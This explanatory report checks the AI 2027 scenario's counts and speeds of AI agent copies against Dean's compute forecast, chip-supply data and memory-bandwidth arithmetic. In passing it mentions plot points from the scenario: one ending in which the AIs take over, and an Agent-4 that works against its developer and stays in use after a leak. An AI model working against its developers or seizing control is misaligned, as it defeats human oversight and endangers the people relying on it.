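# The AI 2027 compute forecast and its numbers of AI agent copies

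## The AI 2027 scenario and its claims about AI copies

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story. It runs from mid-2025 to slightly past the end of 2027 and follows a fictional American company that uses its own AI systems to do AI research. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of its best system, each thinking at about fifty times human speed. Much of the plot depends on figures like this one, because research accelerates only once the copies are numerous and fast enough to take it over. The figures are based on a hardware supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which calculates the number of running AIs from the world's production of AI chips.

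The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, released the scenario on 3 April 2025 after more than half a year of work, according to its launch post, *Our first project*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had earlier worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, who wrote the hardware supplement, was then finishing a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judged that post right about nearly everything except some dates. For instance, the United States restricted chip exports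 to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, with each period based on what would follow from the last, until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and the whole process repeated. This produced the first ending, in which the AIs take over. A second, more hopeful branch was written afterwards from roughly the same premises. The text also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play through the events, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process is good at exposing steps that do not follow from one another. It does much less to test a figure such as 300,000, which depends on factory output and memory chips and has to be checked through Dean's arithmetic.

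AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its main Chinese rival is called DeepCent. OpenBrain differs from an ordinary AI company mostly in its priorities. It builds models mainly to speed up its own research and keeps the strongest ones in-house.

### What a copy is

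A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2's weights take up about three terabytes. Training such a model takes months on enormous clusters of chips, but copying it takes only storage and a network connection, so a company that has trained one capable AI researcher can have as many copies as its hardware can run. Running a trained model is called inference. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

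The weights do not change during a task, so many tasks can share them. A chip, or a group of chips, loads one set of weights (a model instance) and uses it to run many separate streams of work at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of the text read and written so far. Each stream is one parallel copy, so the total number of copies is the number of instances times the number of streams per instance. Running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 therefore does not require 200,000 sets of weights. Chatbots already serve their users this way.

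In a chart accompanying the June 2027 chapter, the AI Futures Project set human thinking speed at 10 words a second. The chart's axis counts tokens, so the project in effect treats a word and a token as the same thing, and 30 times human speed comes to about 300 tokens a second. Tokens are somewhat shorter than English words, so this slightly overstates the copies' speed relative to humans. Agent-3 also does not think only in words. The project expects that by spring 2027 models will pass long lists of numbers from one step of thought to the next, a technique called neuralese, and estimates that a step could then carry over a thousand times as much information as a token does. If so, tokens per second still measures how many steps a copy takes but is a poor guide to how much thinking it does. AI 2027 treats the quality of thinking separately from its speed. In the story, one copy of Agent-4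 slowed to human pace would still be better at AI research than any person.

### The numbers in the scenario

| Point in the story | Model | Parallel copies | Speed relative to human thinking | Implied tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30x | about 300 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | none given | – |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50x | about 500 |
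| October 2027, race ending | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60x | about 600 |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | 400,000 | none given | – |

The last two rows belong only to the race ending, one of the scenario's two endings. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. In the race ending, a joint committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project placed the 60x figure just after that vote and Agent-5 in the following month.

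The text of AI 2027's March entry says the 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, while the chart applies the 30x to the 200,000 copies. Both can be true if each copy runs at 30 times human speed and four copies match one top coder sped up 30 times. But multiplying 200,000 by 30 to get a number of human coders overstates the scenario's claim fourfold.

AI 2027 gives no number of copies after November, though the speed it describes keeps rising. In December, those with access to Agent-5 have the equivalent of the best employee ever, working at 100 times normal speed. By mid-2028, a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, which works out to 200 times normal speed.

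The table counts only the AIs doing OpenBrain's own research, and OpenBrain as a whole runs far more. In March 2027, three other datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce training data around the clock, and from July the public uses a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini.

### From chips to copies

Dean's calculation has four links. The first is the amount of AI computing power in the world, and the second is the share of it that the leading company can use. The third is the part of that share which the company spends on research automation, Dean's label for running AIs that do the company's research. Multiplying these gives a quantity of hardware:

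*world stock × company's share × part spent on research automation = hardware for running AI researchers*

The fourth link turns this hardware into copies running at some speed.

Dean measures the combined performance of different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Dean counts only chips that are at least about a quarter as efficient as the H100. In the forecast, the world's stock reaches 100 million H100e by December 2027. OpenBrain uses an average of 15 million H100e over the last quarter of that year and devotes 6% of that to research automation, which comes to 0.9 million. Dean rounds this to a million.

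The unit suits training models better than running them. During inference, chips spend much of their time fetching weights and stored context from memory, so for the fourth link Dean switched to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processors. A company can use a given set of chips to run many copies slowly or fewer copies fast, so Dean's result is a curve on which OpenBrain picks a point. The June and November entries in the table give a number of copies without a speed, so they cannot be checked against a quantity of hardware. Dean's own points on the curve, 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 in the last, also differ from the scenario's.

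Dean calls the forecasts of chip production, the distribution of chips among companies, and the number and speed of copies "uncertain but informed". Dean describes the forecast of compute usage, the source of the 6% figure, as only "a best guess not an informed forecast". In the supplement's summary, Dean divides the work differently, calling production and distribution relatively informed and independent of the scenario, and everything after them far more conditional on the scenario's rapid progress.

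The summary is the better guide of the two to the copy numbers. The engineering behind the copies calculation may be informed, but the calculation takes the 6% as an input, so its result can be no firmer than that guess. It also assumes that OpenBrain designs an inference chip with the help of its own AIs, and that its best model shrinks to a fifth of its size during 2027 without becoming less capable, because the AIs discover better algorithms. The number of copies therefore depends partly on the copies' own work. If research sped up less than in the scenario, the models would stay larger, and the same chips would run fewer copies or run them more slowly.

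AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast for 2027 is uncertain. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. After that, the effects of AI on AI research compound. The speed of events in 2027 was roughly the authors' median guess, but they found it plausible that the same progress could go up to five times slower or faster.

### The most likely year, and later revisions

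That median concerned how long the changes would take once they had begun, not when they would happen. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast has a long tail, because 2027 can be more likely than any other year even if most of the probability falls after it. As Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, according to Astral Codex Ten, that median had moved to 2028 and the other authors' medians were later still, so Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which OpenBrain has in March 2027 in the scenario, was 2030.

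The forecasts moved later for a while, then earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives new median dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main evidence came from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of the coding tasks that AIs can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That length was doubling faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought.

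In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods to the one based on METR's measurements. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They gave uplift the most weight, and the simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A fuller model, in which the doubling time shortens as more of the work is automated, gave an earlier date. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's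 was January 2030. Each forecast had a range wider than the differences between the forecasts, and Lifland left a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The latest revision is by far the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, since a company that reached it would rather lose all its human researchers than the AIs. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They were most influenced by METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing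 at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they derived a 1.7x speed-up attributable to AI, which they placed five months ahead of the scenario.

These revisions concern when AI like OpenBrain's might exist, not how many copies a company could run. A delay would tend to raise that number, because the stock of chips would grow in the meantime. Even on timing, the November update depends heavily on one uncertain figure. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues, who published in a hurry, allowed for errors in their modelling but thought it very unlikely that these would overturn the conclusions. Assessments of progress against the scenario have also changed quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that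 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this to between 70 and 90%, though the speed-up of research by AI was well behind most of the other measures. In November, that speed-up was the measure Lifland and colleagues put ahead of schedule.

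## How much compute the leading company would have, and how it would be used

The first number in Dean's calculation is the world's stock of AI chips, which outsiders can check fairly well because chip sales show up in company accounts. They can estimate the leading company's share from its spending and electricity use. Companies mostly keep secret how they divide their compute, so the 6% for research automation is the hardest of the three numbers to check.

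### Chip production

Dean derives the world's stock of compute from two growth rates. Each year, chips deliver 1.35 times as much processing for the same area of silicon, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 2.25x a year.

The 1.35x annual gain in performance per unit of chip area continues a historical trend, which Dean compares with Nvidia's product plans. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, the B200 of 2025 and 2026 performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and Dean expects the Rubin chip of 2027 to perform 6 × 10¹⁵. A Rubin chip would also have about 2.4 times the silicon of an H100, so the sixfold gain is only 2.5x per unit of area over three years, or 1.35x a year.

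The 1.65x depends on the supply chain. An AI chip needs processor dies cut from advanced silicon wafers, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two closely enough for fast data transfer. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced wafer output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates this business. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. Packaging and memory capacity are much more limited. Suppliers expanded both about 2.5x in 2024 and then planned for roughly 1.6x a year. Dean expects them to exceed their plans and double capacity annually, but divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

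| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Processing per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced (millions of H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year's end (millions of H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

More than half of the final stock comes from chips made in 2027. Dean calls the production forecast relatively independent of the scenario, but the figure for that year depends on it slightly. On the ordinary trend, processing per unit of area would reach 2.2 times the H100's. Dean uses 2.4, assuming that AIs help companies design a wave of chips specialised for inference. Without that help, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

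Dean correctly identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI hardware from financial filings and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier. A memory shortage is a problem for a forecast of AI copies, because running them depends even more on memory than on processing.

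Dean's H100e figures for the stock are comparable with those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), because their conversion methods give nearly the same result for the Nvidia chips that dominated the stock in 2025. Dean converts chips by total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. *AI Chip Users* compares 8-bit operations.

Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast was close, but partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. It started from 8.5 million and assumed growth of 2.1x during 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, which implies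 a starting point near 7 million.

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for 2026 also looks close. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. About 13 million H100e were sold in 2025. If 2026 brings 2.5 times as many, total sales will pass 50 million by the end of the year. A little over 40 million of those will be running by then, if chips take a quarter to start running after they are sold. If growth continues at the same rate, somewhat more than 100 million will be running by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, the same as Dean's estimate for the whole world in 2023.

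Chips arrive in generations, which smooth yearly rates don't show. Rubin follows Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, by one and a half to two years. Its processor dies are already close to the largest size that the manufacturing equipment can print, so the gain has to come from denser transistors (about 1.4x) and faster clocks (perhaps another 1.4x), for a total of about 2x for 16-bit work. This matches Dean's gain per unit of area, though Dean also expected a chip 1.2 times larger. Nvidia advertised 3.3x for 8-bit work, so from 2027 a count based on 8-bit operations will overstate the stock of compute available for 16-bit training.

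The timing of Rubin is a bigger problem for the forecast than its speed. Large training runs on Rubin were always unlikely before 2027, and Nvidia plans a much bigger version, Rubin Ultra, about a year after the first. A company therefore has to build with Blackwell through 2026, and then has some reason to save part of its spending for Rubin Ultra. Two gigawatts of Blackwell could train a model with about 10²⁸ operations by late 2026, half of what Dean forecasts for Agent-2 by March 2027. A lull in building is most likely between late 2026 and early 2027, when OpenBrain finishes Agent-2 and starts on Agent-3. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July 2026, and Epoch AI sees hints of slower growth that may reflect a gap between generations, though they are not statistically significant. In the scenario, OpenBrain could keep building through such a gap because it urgently needs compute for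 experiments and automated researchers, but a company without that urgency could reasonably wait.

### The leading company's share

AI companies rent much of their hardware, so Dean forecasts who uses the chips separately from who owns them. OpenAI, Dean's example of a leading company, was using about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's stock. Dean expects the leader's share to reach 15–20% by December 2027, though only about 6% of the world's compute would be in its own datacenters. The world's stock would be ten times larger and the leader's share four times larger, so the leader would have about 40 times as much compute as three years earlier, an increase of 3.4x a year.

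Dean expects the AI companies to gain this extra share by using their growing revenue to outbid smaller cloud customers. He also expects Google to go from using about 30% of its AI chips for developing general AI to using 90%. Something like this has begun. In 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 datacenter, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of a second site. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year.

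The table compares Dean's forecast and the power figure from AI 2027 with Epoch AI's estimates and with the company plans and outside forecasts that Epoch AI collected.

| Leading company | Forecast | Estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6M H100e | OpenAI 1.74M H100e |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16B | OpenAI about $16B |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30–40B | OpenAI about $50B |
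| Power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 GW each |
| Power, end of 2027 | about 10 GW | OpenAI "low double-digit" GW |

The spending forecasts are ranges because Dean gives different figures in the sections on compute usage and finances. The 1.6 million figure comes from Dean's assumption of a 9% share of a stock of 18 million while Agent-1 trains.

Power is a poor substitute for a count of chips. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of the two years. The last figure works out to 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, while Dean expected 0.75, so each gigawatt ran about a third less computing power than forecast. The scenario's 6 GW for 2026 also doesn't match Dean's chip count. At Dean's 0.7 kilowatts per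 H100e, it would run more than 8 million H100e, but Dean gives OpenBrain an average of only 7 million even in the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thinks 5–6 GW would mean another fourfold increase in computing power, which would leave OpenAI with about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026. Measured in H100e, the leading company is therefore close to Dean's forecast.

Compute has cost more than forecast. Dean expected the cost of owning an H100e to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026, but rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Some of the spending above the forecast has therefore gone to higher prices rather than more compute.

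There is no single leader like OpenBrain, though. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, and OpenAI's figure is well within that range. Anthropic had 1.19 million and has since been catching up. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year, against 3x at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The close race has little effect on the forecast numbers of AI agent copies, because the leading company in Dean's forecast can represent any of the top three. OpenAI used about 11% of the compute running at the end of 2025. If its compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's total triples, its share will reach 19% by the end of 2027.

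### How the company would divide its compute

Dean splits the company's compute among six uses.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

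Synthetic data is text that models write to train other models, and experiments are runs that test new research ideas. External deployment means serving paying customers. Its share of compute falls by more than half, but the amount grows from about 75,000 H100e to 2 million. In 2027 OpenBrain keeps training the model it built in 2026 rather than starting a large new one from scratch, and it uses most of its new chips for experiments.

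For 2024, Dean worked from public evidence about OpenAI. An average of 1,000 H100s would have given each of 1,000 employees about 16 minutes of AI output a day, which seemed reasonable for staff with early access to new models. But 1,000 of 250,000 H100s is 0.4%, and the forecast lists 1%. Dean has no comparable calculation for the rise to 6%, but reasons that staff will run more copies and let each one work longer, until the AIs have more ideas than the company can test.

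The 6% comes to about 400,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2027. Dean's rounding makes the figures for the second and third quarters, and the million for the fourth, about 11% too high, but this error is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the 6%. The hardware for research automation is forecast to grow about 900-fold between 2024 and late 2027. Growth in the company's stock of chips accounts for a factor of 60, and this part of the forecast has held up well so far. The remaining factor of 15 comes from the rise in research automation's share from 0.4% to 6%, which is based only on Dean's judgement.

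OpenAI's actual use of compute seems to differ from the forecast. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to serving users, whereas Dean gave external deployment 30%. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, whereas Dean gave training runs ten times as much as experiments. Some of this difference may come from how the work is labeled, since a failed attempt at a large model could count as either. But if experiments already used most of that compute in 2024, the surge in experiments that Dean expects in 2027 would be much smaller than it looks.

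The best evidence on internal use is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents worked about 25 hours, or 3.1 such days. Dean's estimate for 2024 was 16 minutes, although an agent's working time also includes waiting for programs to finish.

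OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute this takes, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If 10% of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, a thousand researchers use at least $940,000 a day. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day, so each thousand researchers would account for around 0.7% of that. The true share could be several times higher if the heaviest users spend far more than $7,000. It could also be lower, because customers' prices normally include a margin over the cost of running the model. Dean's figure for 2026 is 4%.

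The gap could close quickly. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month, and two or three more doublings would bring it to Dean's figure. The growth has also been uneven. The median researcher's daily spending stayed around $150 from June into July, then jumped to $600 by late August. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, usage depends heavily on how good the latest model is, and a steady rise from 4% to 6% is unlikely.

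Each H100e can also run about 1.8x as many agents as a year earlier. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing power grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Dean projects a similar gain, 2x in memory bandwidth, from the custom inference chip that OpenBrain designs in 2027. Ordinary commercial chips may supply much of that improvement without help from OpenBrain's AIs.

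### The authors' grading of 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They measured the pace of each quantitative prediction relative to the scenario, so 50% means that the measure moved half as fast as predicted. The 15 predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Because seven of them concerned compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first so that compute would not dominate, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%. Their headline figure of about 65% suits their main interest, which is how capable AIs become, but it understates how well the hardware forecast did, because compute growth was mostly on pace.

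The measures that lagged the forecast were mainly measures of capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. The estimated speed-up of AI research at the end of 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed for the start of the year, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. On METR's measure of coding tasks, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

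Revenue, which has to pay for the chips, ran slightly ahead of the forecast. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Dean forecast that the leading company would have revenue of $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly approaching that annual rate by May, according to Epoch AI, after starting the year at $9 billion.

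The size of the largest training run is the one compute prediction that may have failed badly. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought, with wide uncertainty, that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In Dean's forecast, Agent-1 finishes training a year later with 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI put Grok 4, then the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, an eighth of that. The companies had roughly as many chips as Dean expected but apparently used less of their compute on single large runs, which fits the evidence that serving customers and running experiments took more of it.

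Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Spending figures from autumn 2026 show little sign of a slowdown, but Epoch AI explains why one should come. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute because they have taken a larger share of it. If they start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the stock, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep growing 4x a year, they would then need investment in AI hardware to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI sharply speeds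 up the whole economy. If OpenBrain's AIs arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, the company would have more chips than in Dean's forecast, but probably not the twelve times as many that two more years of growth at 3.4x a year would give.

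## From chips to copies: how many AIs run, and how fast

The 6% budget gives OpenBrain about 400,000 H100e for research automation in early 2027. The number and speed of the copies this hardware can run depend mainly on its memory.

### Why more copies run more slowly

For each new token, a chip has to fetch the copy's KV cache as well as the model's weights. The cache stores the results of processing everything the copy has read and written so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again.

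Copies that share an instance move forward together, one token each per step. The chip reads the weights once per step for all of them, but it reads each copy's cache separately. *Token economics* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the length of a step as either the time for arithmetic or the time for memory reads, whichever is longer. The memory time is:

*(size of weights + batch size × cache per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth*

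With more copies in the batch, each reading of the weights yields more tokens, so total output rises. But each step takes longer, so every copy slows down. A company can speed the copies up by splitting each instance of the model across several chips, which read different parts of the data at the same time. The same hardware then holds fewer instances, and the chips have to keep exchanging results.

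### The inputs and the two extremes

Dean estimates the model's size from GPT-4o, which may have used 200 billion parameters per token. The 2027 model has about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and size grows with the square root of compute. That gives 6.3 trillion parameters, which Dean rounds up to 10 trillion.

These are dense-equivalent parameters. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. In Dean's conversion, a mixture with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, costs as much to run as a dense model with 10 trillion. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB.

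The cache takes up 25 GB per copy, assuming an average context of 20,000 tokens and a model with 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. For each token, the model stores two sets of numbers per layer at 4 bits per number, and a common technique for sharing them within the model cuts the total tenfold.

The hardware is the 2027-IC, a hypothetical in-house inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second. It contains as much silicon as 60 H100s, and equals 100 of them in processing and 200 in bandwidth. Although it is called a chip, it has more memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, which has 13.4 TB and 576 TB a second according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

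Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips. The first runs as many copies as possible by giving each chip its own instance of the model. The weights take 5 TB, other uses take 1.8 TB, and the remaining 11 TB holds the caches of 440 copies. Each step reads 16 TB, so 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second, or 4.5 times human speed. The second runs copies as fast as possible by spreading each instance across ten chips and serving only ten copies from it. Each step then reads about 5.3 TB at 7,200 TB a second, so 1,000 copies run at 1,350 tokens a second. These copies are 30 times faster than the first set, but the chips produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

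### The points in between

Dean drew a curve between the extremes without giving a formula for it. The following reconstruction reproduces both extremes and the supplement's figure for early 2027:

*speed = (chips per instance × 720) ÷ (5 + batch size × 0.025)*

OpenBrain has 4,000 chips in early 2027, and each group of four holds one instance of the model, which makes 1,000 instances. If each instance runs a batch of 300 copies, there are 300,000 copies in total. Each step then reads 12.5 TB at 2,880 TB a second, so each copy runs at 230 tokens a second. With a batch of 200, 200,000 copies run at 288 tokens a second each, which is close to the scenario's "30x" for March. The scenario and the supplement therefore give different numbers of copies for the same hardware.

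Groups of four chips are a choice that fits the published figure, and the speed depends heavily on group size. The same 300,000 copies would run at 105 tokens a second with one chip per instance and at 303 with ten. No group size could raise the speed above 384 tokens a second, because the chips would still have to read every cache.

If OpenBrain keeps 1,000 instances all year and the cache stays at 25 GB, the formula also comes close to the later quarters:

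| 2027 | Chips (2027-IC) | Model size | Copies | Dean's tokens per second | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4,000 | 10T | 300,000 | 230 | 230 |
| Second quarter | 6,000 | 10T | 400,000 | 290 | 288 |
| Third quarter | 8,000 | 5T | 500,000 | 360 | 384 |
| Fourth quarter | 10,000 | 2T | 600,000 | 430 | 450 |

By the fourth quarter, caches make up 15 of the 16 TB read in each step, so shrinking the model matters less than it seems to. If it still had 10 trillion parameters, 600,000 copies would run at 360 tokens a second instead of 450. Most of the growth comes from having more chips. But smaller models usually have smaller caches too, and allowing for that would make the later copies considerably faster.

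The scenario's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed are also consistent with the formula. On the third quarter's chips, the formula gives 576 tokens a second for each copy, more than the 500 required for that speed.

### Whether the chips can do the arithmetic

The formula covers only memory reads. Dean did not publish a check of whether the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough, but the supplement's inputs are enough to make one. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. At 230 tokens a second each, 300,000 copies produce 69 million tokens a second, which takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second for a 10-trillion-parameter model. The 400,000 H100e supply 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 4 bits they could supply four times that, or 1.6 × 10²¹, but only at full efficiency. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs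 of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and found that Nvidia chips reached about 65% of their advertised rate. At that efficiency, the chips would supply 1.0 × 10²¹ operations a second at 4 bits, so a dense model would not run at Dean's speed.

A sparse model with 2.5 trillion active parameters needs a quarter of the arithmetic, which the chips can easily handle. But its 20 trillion total parameters take up 10 TB rather than 5, and a batch of 300 copies uses nearly all of them at every step. In groups of four chips, the copies would slow to 165 tokens a second. Groups of eight with batches of 600 would bring the speed back to 230 tokens a second, but would require more communication between chips.

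The problem disappears if 10 trillion is the model's total parameter count. Nesov (2026), in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated from hardware limits that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters in total and 1.3 trillion active. Such a model would occupy the same 5 TB as Dean's and need about an eighth as much arithmetic as a dense model of that size. AI companies rarely disclose these sizes, so the estimate is only an informed guess, but a model like this is a more plausible Agent-3 than a dense one.

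Dean's calculation also leaves out the computation needed to process input. For coding agents, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, and a new input token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token. With 2.5 trillion active parameters and 65% efficiency, the chips could process only about two new input tokens for each output token. That may be enough, because an agent's input is mostly text that the model has already processed and cached. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found extremely high reuse of cached text in agent workloads.

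### Longer contexts

An average context of 20,000 tokens is realistic for current agents. Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents' requests average around 25,000 tokens, though a session can easily reach several hundred thousand. An AI doing research on one problem for days might need contexts that long.

At 200,000 tokens, each cache in Dean's model would take 250 GB. The 4,000 chips could then hold about 236,000 copies, running at 45 tokens a second. To keep the speed at 230 tokens a second, OpenBrain would have to cut back to 30,000 copies.

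Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, found that larger batches cannot solve this problem for models with ordinary attention, the mechanism that uses the cache. Mistral Large 2, for example, is a dense model with 123 billion parameters that stores 360 KB per token of context. At 100,000 tokens, each copy's cache is 36 GB, and with more than about seven copies the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens produced.

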